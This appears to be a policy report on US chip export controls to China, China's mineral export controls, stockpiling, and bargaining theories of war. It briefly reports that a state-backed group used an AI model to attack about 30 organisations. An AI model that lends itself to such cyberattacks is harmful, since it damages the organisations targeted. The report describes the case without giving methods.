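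During that time the United States also began licensing much better chips for China. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips there, and the department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about 26% of the request. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some recipients joined that list only after getting their licences. Being on the list also doesn't show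 that the chips were for military use.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved. NDTV's *Amid Jensen Huang Row, Nvidia Stops Shipping 'Hopper' Chips To China* quotes Chandy Ye, a lawyer who says that Chinese authorities had been steering companies away from the H200 since January. So both governments were holding back the trade before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips.

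### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips without a licence from a Malaysian data centre that somebody else owned. It needed a licence to buy the same chips, even for a subsidiary in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to such a data centre if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China. The same applies to companies with headquarters in Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

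A large amount means more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. The rule also applies if an operator finds Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

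DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. The same training would take about five months on 750 of those chips. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like V3 abroad without the data centre needing a licence, but the leading developers now use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The company could perhaps also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. That would help it serve customers, but training one large model this way would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

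The rule depends on sellers knowing who the final customers are. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The bureau regards these countries as likely places for smugglers to divert chips.

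Chip factories also face new checks. TSMC or any other factory making an advanced processor must assume that the chip needs a licence unless the chip's designer has trusted status or the factory can show that the chip falls outside the controls. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips through a front company. But designers in Israel, a friendly country, can't use one of the routes to trusted status, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

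Congress may tighten the controls further. By 3 December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but neither chamber had passed the final package. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over changes to the export rules. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their chips are, and the tracking technology might also help to verify a treaty. The Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

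### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China, and the evidence for any estimate is weak. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all as powerful as an H100, they had about as much processing power as the million or so H20s that analysts think Nvidia sold to China legally that year.

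Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country and send them on with false papers. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, so reaching the middle estimate would take dozens of networks this size.

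Renting is easier, and was mostly legal. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If he is right, overseas data centres had become an important source of compute for Chinese AI companies. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The United States has never allowed these chips to be sold to China. But even if the study is right, the patterns can't show where the chips were, and a company that rented them in Malaysia before November may have broken no American rule.

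### What Huawei can make

Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes on older ASML machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. SMIC still used this method to make a processor more advanced than many American officials had expected, which Huawei launched in a phone in August 2023. Huawei also got many AI processors from TSMC by ordering through another company, before TSMC discovered this in 2024.

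In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the American controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has about four-fifths of the processing power of an H100. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all the chips that the United States licensed for China by May, those chips would have supplied nearly twice as much processing power as the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in the whole of 2026.

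McGuire estimated in late 2025 that the total processing power of the chips Huawei makes would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to about 2% in 2027, mainly because Nvidia was improving faster. He supports strict controls, and his estimate relies on Huawei's published plans and on guesses about how many working chips SMIC can produce. Memory may limit Huawei as much as processors do. Huawei acquired most of its foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 restrictions, and Chinese memory makers are still trying to catch up.

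Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips and does more raw arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but it uses about four times as much electricity. China can build power stations quickly, so electricity is less of an obstacle than the number of chips.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese models?

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. The research organisation Epoch AI found in early 2026 that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than fourteen. Critics take this as a sign that the controls have failed.

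Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without export controls. Chinese developers trained many of their models on chips they bought before a rule changed, rented abroad or got from smugglers. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Its success is therefore evidence against the way the 2022 rule was written, but weaker evidence of what a tighter rule would do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

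Chinese developers also need fewer resources to follow American developers than they would need to lead, because they can read published research and train on the answers of American models. A shortage of compute is more likely to limit how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve than to stop them from training one good model. Comparing the two countries' best models would therefore miss most of the shortage's effect.

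### The case that controls help China's chipmakers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the best-known critic of the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% while Chinese competitors gained business and government support. Huang had a financial interest in opposing the controls because they reduce Nvidia's sales to China, but the mechanism he described is plausible. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which uses the revenue to improve its chips. Programmers also start writing software for Huawei's chips, which makes it easier for other customers to switch.

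But China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. When the United States allowed H200 sales, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Selling China more American chips may therefore do little to weaken its determination to replace them.

The effect also depends on the type of control. A ban on selling chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on selling equipment limits how many chips it can make for them. Huawei would benefit most if chip sales were strictly restricted and equipment sales were allowed, and American policy has at times come close to that. ASML still expects to make about 20% of its revenue in China this year, mostly from older machines that the rules allow.

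Equipment controls may not work indefinitely either. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people involved thought 2030 more realistic. If that is right, the controls might preserve the American advantage in chipmaking for several more years but not permanently. How much those years matter depends on whether a lead in AI would last. The controls also have a drawback now, because China has responded by restricting minerals that American industry needs.

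### How much armed forces need the best chips

The Commerce Department justifies the November rule by arguing that advanced models could help an adversary to develop weapons, spy on computer networks and disrupt them. Much military AI needs far less compute than those models. A drone that recognises a vehicle and steers towards it runs a small model on a chip light enough to carry. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module for robots, in a Russian V2U attack drone. Even the most powerful Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, less than a quarter of the 2022 limit. Developers can train a drone's model on a handful of ordinary graphics chips, so controls on data-centre chips will do little to stop a country from automating its drones.

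Armed forces also buy AI chips in quantities so small that border checks would easily miss them. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them American designs. Public records surely omit many purchases, but a few dozen chips are enough for a lot of military research.

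Planning tools based on large language models need more computing power, but they don't need a frontier data centre. One server with eight H200s can hold and run DeepSeek's V3, and the November limit is equivalent to more than 90 such servers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek-based system to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would have taken human planners 48 hours. These are the researchers' own figures, and they don't show whether the assessments were good. But if such tools are useful, an army can get them by copying a model that a civilian company has already trained and published.

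A shortage of compute would probably hurt cyber operations more than any other use. An attacker can run thousands of copies of a model at once to search software for flaws, so more chips let it search more. Better models also find flaws that weaker ones miss, and training them takes far more chips than running them. But the attacker may not need its own chips. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Chip controls can't prevent this, because Anthropic was running the model.

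A country that is short of chips may also still have enough for its military. If China had only the 80,000 or so chips that Nvidia's recent sales imply, it could give its armed forces 5,000 and let companies such as Tencent go without. The controls could still hold back the armed forces by slowing the companies whose models they use, but this would take longer and depend on how far those companies had progressed.

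## How mineral export controls work and what weapons depend on

China dominates the refining of several minerals much as the United States and its allies dominate advanced chips. Since 2023 it has required export licences for a growing list of them, and for eleven months it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The trade is small in value. American companies imported about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, but manufacturers can't build the most modern radars without gallium.

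### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust. Separating them is harder than mining them, because they occur together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A refinery dissolves the ore and passes the solution through a long series of tanks, each separating the elements slightly more. Many ores also contain thorium and uranium, so the refinery has to store radioactive waste. Other factories then turn the refined oxides into metal, alloy powder and finally magnets.

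China's share of rare earth production rises at each step from mine to magnet. According to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, in 2024 China had 60% of the mining and 91% of the refining of the four rare earths that matter most for magnets (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium). It also made 94% of sintered magnets, the strongest common type. A new mine elsewhere therefore adds little security if its ore still goes to China for refining. This dependence can be hard to see in trade statistics. The United States buys rare earth compounds and metals from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia, but *Rare Earths* (2026), a US Geological Survey data sheet, traces these back to material from Australia, China and elsewhere.

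Gallium is an even clearer case, because hardly anyone mines it directly. Refineries extract it while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that the world's bauxite holds more than a million tonnes of gallium. The world produced 900 tonnes in 2025, and China made 99% of it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016. Even at American import prices, a year's world output is worth only about $500 million, so gallium is a minor business for an aluminium company.

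### What the materials do in weapons

The germanium and antimony figures in this table come from two more US Geological Survey data sheets, *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) and *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026).

| Material | China's share | Main military uses | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet rare earths | 60% of mining, 91% of refining (2024) | Drone motors, motors that steer missiles | Weaker or heavier magnets |
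| Gallium | 99% of primary production (2025) | Radar and radio chips | None for many military chips |
| Germanium | Largest producer, but no reliable figure | Infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites | Special glass in some lenses |
| Antimony | 36% of mining (2025) | Hardening the lead in bullets, primers that ignite cartridges | Few for ammunition |

Gallium nitride withstands higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, so a radar that uses it can transmit more power and detect targets further away. Germanium lets through infrared radiation that ordinary glass blocks, so it is useful in thermal sights and missile seekers. Dysprosium and terbium keep magnets from losing strength when they get hot. Klochko puts antimonial lead and ammunition together at 40% of American antimony use, but that figure includes car batteries, so ammunition alone accounts for less.

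Nvidia's AI processors are made of silicon, so a shortage of gallium would not stop TSMC from making them. Mineral controls could still affect AI indirectly, through the magnets in chipmaking machines and data-centre equipment, and through the germanium in optical fibre.

The Pentagon has estimated that an F-35 fighter contains more than 900 pounds (about 410 kilograms) of rare earths, a destroyer about 2,400 kilograms and an attack submarine about 4,200 kilograms. At roughly 190 aircraft a year, F-35 production would need about 78 tonnes of rare earths. China exported 58,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2024, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Rare earths make up about 30% of a magnet's weight, so the fighters would need less than half a percent of the rare earths in those exports. Small drones need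 even less. If the motors of one drone contain 50 grams of magnets, a million drones need 50 tonnes of magnets.

A small part can hold up an expensive weapon. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting F-35s for about a month after learning that one magnet contained a Chinese alloy banned by American law, even though the magnet worked. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a company making drone parts for the American military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China.

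### Four years of controls

A Chinese exporter of a controlled mineral must apply to the Ministry of Commerce for a licence and name the buyer and the final use. The ministry can approve the sale, refuse it or take a long time to decide. China announced the first of these controls on 3 July 2023, according to Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy. The table lists them alongside the main American measures, including tariffs.

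| Date | United States and allies | China |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad chip controls | |
| 30 June 2023 | The Netherlands restricts some chipmaking machines | |
| 3 July 2023 | | Licences for gallium and germanium, from August |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | |
| 20 October 2023 | | Licences for more types of graphite |
| 21 December 2023 | | Ban on exporting technology for refining rare earths |
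| 15 August 2024 | | Licences for antimony |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on memory and more equipment | |
| 3 December 2024 | | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, and on all dual-use goods for its military |
| 4 February 2025 | 10% tariff on Chinese goods | Licences for tungsten and four other metals |
| 2 April 2025 | "Reciprocal" tariffs | |
| 4 April 2025 | | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
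| 29 September 2025 | The Entity List extends to companies half-owned by listed ones | |
| 9 October 2025 | | Controls on five more rare earths, equipment, technology and foreign-made products |
| November 2025 | Pause of the September rule | Pause of the October rules and the US mineral ban |
| 9 November 2026 | | Pause of the October rules extended to 10 January 2027 |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on overseas data centres | |
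| 24 November 2026 | | Pause of the US mineral ban extended to 27 January 2027 |

The most ambitious of these controls is *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which covers goods made outside China. A Japanese company selling a $10 magnet to a German customer would need a licence from Beijing if the magnet contained as little as one cent's worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.1% of its value. American rules on foreign goods are similar, but the usual threshold is 25%. The notice also covers certain magnets made abroad with Chinese rare earths and Chinese technology, as the American foreign direct product rule does for chips. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) draws the same comparison.

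The ministry would normally refuse licences for any foreign military, not just the American one. It would decide case by case on materials for making advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. The notice requires each seller to pass a written declaration to the next buyer to help trace the material. China would still depend heavily on foreign companies to report honestly. It paused the rule before the part on foreign-made goods took effect.

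### What the truce leaves in place

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in late October 2025 and agreed to a one-year trade truce. China's commitments were narrower than headlines about lifting its mineral ban suggested.

| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony | In force |
| Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | In force |
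| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military uses | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for other US buyers | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Stricter checks on graphite for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Controls on five more rare earths, refining equipment and battery materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
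| The 0.1% rule on foreign-made products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The military ban survives because *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) has two clauses. The first bans all dual-use exports to American military users. The second covers exports of gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite and superhard materials to the United States in general. China suspended only the second clause, as the law firm Clark Hill explains in *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that the ban on military buyers remained in effect. The truce therefore helps American carmakers more than weapons makers. A company that supplies both has to convince a Chinese exporter that none of its order will be used in weapons.

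Electronic components that contain a processed magnet don't need a rare earth export licence, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. So a manufacturer may be able to import a finished component even when it can't import the magnet on its own.

Each government complains about how the other is keeping the truce. In early November Treasury Secretary Bessent urged China to carry out its commitments "fully and immediately", according to The National. China objected that the American rule on overseas data centres violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China.

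### Does the sequence fit action and reaction?

The dates suggest that China uses mineral controls to respond to American and allied measures. Of the eight new Chinese controls in the table up to October 2025, six came within ten days after such a measure. Those ten-day periods cover only about 7% of the three years from October 2022, so chance would produce less than one match on average. This comparison overstates the pattern, because the table leaves out many smaller American measures, and China did not answer some of those with mineral controls. But China's December 2024 ban came one day after new American chip controls, and in October 2025 China copied the 50% ownership test that the United States had introduced ten days earlier.

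Many of the triggers had nothing to do with chips. China imposed the controls of February and April 2025 in response to tariffs, and the antimony licences of August 2024 had no obvious trigger. China must also have prepared some rules well in advance, since officials are unlikely to write detailed lists of rare earth alloys and processing equipment in ten days. American measures may therefore have influenced the timing of China's controls more than the decision to impose them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the ministry said it issued the October rules because foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths to military users. Bargaining was another likely motive, because the rules were to take full effect only after Trump and Xi had met.

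Some responses did not provoke stronger ones, whereas Richardson's equations would predict continued escalation in an unstable race. China's controls on rare earths helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and both governments then suspended some of their measures. In November 2026, eight days after the United States published the data-centre rule, China extended its pause on the mineral ban. The two countries' leaders had met during those eight days, and each government seems to have expected to lose more than it gained from a renewed trade war.

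### A ban that leaked and licences that did not

The ban on sales to the United States ran from December 2024 to November 2025, so American import figures for 2025 show how well it worked. The table uses estimates by Schnebele, Tolcin and Klochko, and for germanium it gives the European price.

| Material | US imports, 2024 | US imports, 2025 | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal | 11,000 kg | 25,000 kg | +32% |
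| Germanium, metal and dioxide | 32,000 kg | 24,000 kg | +106% |
| Antimony oxide | 24,000 tonnes | 39,000 tonnes | +144% |

Imports of two of the three materials rose, probably because traders in other countries bought them from China and resold them to American customers. The ban covered such resales. Thomson Reuters describes this as new for a Chinese export rule, but it is hard to enforce abroad. Refiners outside China produced only about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium in 2025. Much of the 25,000 kilograms that reached the United States must therefore have come from China, recycling or older stocks.

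The rare earth licensing rules of April 2025 did far more immediate damage, although they did not ban exports. China's exports of the seven elements and their magnets fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe had to cut production or temporarily close factories. The rules covered exports to every country, so traders elsewhere had little to resell to American buyers. Exports recovered once the ministry began granting licences, but at one point in 2025 some rare earths sold in Europe for six times their price in China.

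The IEA estimates that the October 2025 rules, if China enforced them fully, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of the goods that depend on rare earths, and actual losses would depend on how many licences China refused and how quickly manufacturers adapted. Losing access to rare earths is a greater danger to manufacturers than paying more for them, since the IEA estimates that tripling their price would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car.

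### How long a stockpile lasts

American companies held about 3,400 kilograms of gallium at the end of 2025 and used about 19,000 during the year. At that rate, their stocks would last about two months without imports. The government could make the stocks last longer by reserving them for weapons makers, but it doesn't publish how much gallium those companies use. The following example assumes weapons makers use 10% of the total in peacetime and three times as much in a war.

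Building a replacement refinery might take four years. In December 2025 Korea Zinc and the American government announced a $7.4 billion smelter in Tennessee that will produce gallium, germanium and antimony, among other metals. They expect production to start in 2029.

| Users | Use per year | How long 3,400 kg lasts | Stock needed for four years | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in peacetime | 19,000 kg | 2 months | 76,000 kg | $44 million |
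| Weapons makers, in peacetime | 1,900 kg | 21 months | 7,600 kg | $4.4 million |
| Weapons makers, in wartime | 5,700 kg | 7 months | 22,800 kg | $13 million |

Even the largest stock in the table would cost less than one F-35. Buying 76 tonnes quickly would raise the price, but the stock would still cost little for the protection it gives. The harder problem is that weapons makers need finished chips rather than raw metal. In 2025 the United States imported about $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers, the discs from which factories make chips. That was eight times the value of its gallium metal imports. A reserve of metal could replace the imported wafers only if American plants could make enough of their own.

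The same reasoning applies to rare earths. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of vulnerable imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. A year is probably too short, because new rare earth mines take about eight years on average to develop and refineries can wait several years for specialised equipment. A government that cannot replace a supply knows roughly when its stocks will run out, as Japan's did after the American oil embargo of 1941.

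The American government has kept smaller reserves than this calculation justifies. Its plan for fiscal year 2025 allowed it to buy up to 700 tonnes of antimony, less than six days of national consumption. The plan also allowed it to sell up to 5,000 kilograms of germanium while the price was rising steeply.

### Price floors, shares and new refineries

Since then the United States has spent much more. In July 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon's stockpile $2 billion. In February 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve for manufacturers, including $10 billion in loans from the government's Export-Import Bank. The administration's much larger funding request for critical minerals in 2027 depends on the stalled reconciliation plan.

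New refineries outside China need more than construction loans. According to the IEA's 2026 outlook, they cost about 50% more to run than refineries in the dominant country, which for most of these minerals is China, and 20% to more than 150% more to build. Chinese producers could also bankrupt them by lowering prices. A price floor protects against this. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, which owns the only large rare earth mine in the United States, at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is $70, the government pays the other $40. The Pentagon also bought $400 million of the company's shares, a stake of about 15%, and agreed to take magnets from a new factory for ten years.

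MP Materials expects to open that factory in 2028 and wants to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year after that. *Seltene Erden* (2026), an article on a German stock-market website, cites an estimate that the United States needed about 48,000 tonnes of these magnets in 2025 and made 300. The company's target would cover about a fifth of that combined civilian and military demand, and would more than meet the armed forces' needs, provided the company could make the right types. From 1 January 2027, American law will ban Chinese magnets and tungsten from American weapons, so military contractors will have to find other suppliers even if China never cuts them off.

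The projects for other minerals are at an early stage. The Pentagon conditionally awarded $80 million to an antimony mine in Idaho, where construction began in October 2025. It also gave $29.9 million to a company that plans to recover gallium from industrial waste in Louisiana. In October 2025, the United States and Australia signed a minerals agreement that includes a gallium plant at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery in Western Australia. The plant is one of the main projects described in AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*, and its planned output of 100 tonnes a year is about five times what American manufacturers use. GTR's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* reports that Australia is also setting up a mineral reserve and financing its first refinery for separated rare earths, at Eneabba.

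Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023. The IEA warns that governments have paid out much less than they promised. China's share of rare earth refining has begun to fall slightly because of new American projects and higher production in Malaysia, but refining of most other critical minerals became more concentrated in 2025.

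### How fast the leverage fades

China's leverage over a customer should shrink once the customer finds other suppliers or learns to use less. The best-known test began in September 2010, when Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after it collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near disputed islands. Japanese companies soon reported that Chinese rare earth shipments had stopped. China denied imposing an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how much trade stopped.

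Japan's government then paid companies to recycle rare earths and design products that needed less of them. It also helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company that built a refinery in Malaysia. The IEA reports that these policies cut Japan's total demand for rare earths by 30% from its 2010 level, and China's share of Japanese rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. But Japan remained dependent on China, which tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan again in January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan.

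Outside Japan, the effort mostly faded along with the shortage. Rare earth prices collapsed after 2011, and Molycorp, which then owned the Californian mine that MP Materials runs today, filed for bankruptcy in 2015. China's share of sintered magnet production rose from about half in 2005 to 94% in 2024. Its leverage grew because customers went back to buying cheap Chinese magnets, which today's price floors are meant to prevent.

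Companies may behave differently this time. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on American companies that moved their purchases away from China during the 2018–19 trade war. These companies took an average of three years to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia. Mint expects many companies that have made this investment to keep their new suppliers, even if those suppliers cost more. The research covered ordinary imports, for which alternative suppliers already existed.

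China can also restrict the materials that manufacturers switch to. After the April 2025 controls, many magnet makers began replacing dysprosium and terbium with holmium, another rare earth. In October China added holmium to its list. The October rules also covered refining equipment, which new plants abroad often have to buy from China. For one process that improves magnets, the IEA knows of only one equipment supplier outside China, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

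China's leverage will therefore last longer for some minerals than for others. If it opens and performs as planned, the Wagerup plant alone could supply all the gallium metal the United States uses. Replacing Chinese magnets will take longer. The IEA expects that in 2035 existing operations outside China, including their planned expansions, will meet about half of the demand there for mined magnet rare earths, a quarter of the demand for refined ones and well under a fifth of the demand for magnets. The entirely new projects announced so far would add to this supply but still leave a shortage.

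## Whether cutting off a rival makes war more likely

Governments use export controls to weaken a rival without fighting it. But a state that expects to keep getting weaker relative to its rival has a reason to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. China might think this way about chips if it expected the American lead in AI to grow. The United States is less likely to think this way about minerals, because its dependence on imports should fall as new refineries open.

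### Why rivals can miss a bargain that suits both

War destroys lives and wealth, so if two governments agree on who would probably win, both do better by dividing whatever is in dispute according to those odds than by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, then asked why rational leaders would fail to reach it. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets.

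Suppose one state is growing stronger while its rival declines. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future power, and its rival would like to accept. But no court can enforce the promise, and Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war so that it doesn't have to fight or bargain later from a weaker position.

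Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining, and they divide a benefit worth 1 a year for ever. The number δ is how much they value next year's benefit compared with this year's, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state can expect to get by fighting in year t. Bargaining breaks down if

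δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much state 1's fighting position improves in a year, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. When the improvement is larger, state 1 cannot credibly offer enough to make state 2 wait.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so B is 10. Suppose also that state 1 would have a 40% chance of winning a war today and that fighting would destroy a fifth of the benefit. Then M₁ is 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2, M₂ is 4.8, and peace saves 2. If state 2 waits, it can get at most all of this year's benefit, plus whatever state 1 cannot take by force from next year on.

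| State 1's chance of winning next year | Improvement in its position | Saving from peace | State 2's best result if it waits | State 2's result if it fights now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 2.56 | 2 | 4.24 | 4.8 |

With the small shift, state 2 can do better by waiting, so peace is possible. With the large shift, state 2 does better by fighting, even if state 1 gives up everything for the first year. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the rise from 40% to 80% took four years in equal steps, state 2 could get up to 5.8 by waiting, so peace would be possible.

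To meet this condition with these numbers, state 1's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 32 percentage points in a single year, or by more than 25 if both states valued the future as much as the present. Ordinary economic growth is far too slow to cause such a rise. Nuclear weapons could cause one, and some people expect that superintelligence could too.

### When trade stops restraining a country

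Liberal theorists argue that trade prevents war because fighting would interrupt that trade. Realists reply that dependence on trade makes a country vulnerable, so it may try to seize the resources and markets it needs. The American political scientist Dale Copeland tried to settle the argument in his book *Economic Interdependence and War*. According to the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, there is considerable evidence for both sides, and Copeland argues that the effect of dependence varies with what leaders expect of future trade.

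Suppose continued trade is worth 10 to a country and losing it would cost 20. If the country's leaders see a 10% chance of losing it, they expect a net gain of 7. If they see a 50% chance, they expect a net loss of 5, even though current trade is the same. Copeland argues that a highly dependent country that expects such a loss may go to war to secure its supplies. By the same reasoning, a country that trades little today may stay peaceful because it expects trade to recover.

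Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Copeland's theory doesn't trace these expectations to objective features of the international system. Without that link, the theory is hard to test. A historian who infers leaders' pessimism from their decision to go to war will always find that pessimism came before war.

### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In late July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in America. Officials then refused to release money for oil, and Britain and the Dutch colonial government in the East Indies imposed restrictions of their own. Japan had enough oil for roughly two years, or less if it fought a major war. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began a campaign to capture the oilfields of the East Indies.

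Both theories fit these events. Japan depended heavily on imported oil and had little hope of buying it again on terms it could accept. Power was also shifting against Japan quickly. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944, because Congress had approved an enormous shipbuilding programme. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, but it could not guarantee that it would keep selling oil afterwards.

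Waiting also used up Japan's oil, since its navy burned some every day it stayed in port. Powell treats the cost of keeping the peace as a separate cause of war. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". Eisenhower could fund deterrence from a growing economy, whereas Japan could not replace the oil it was using.

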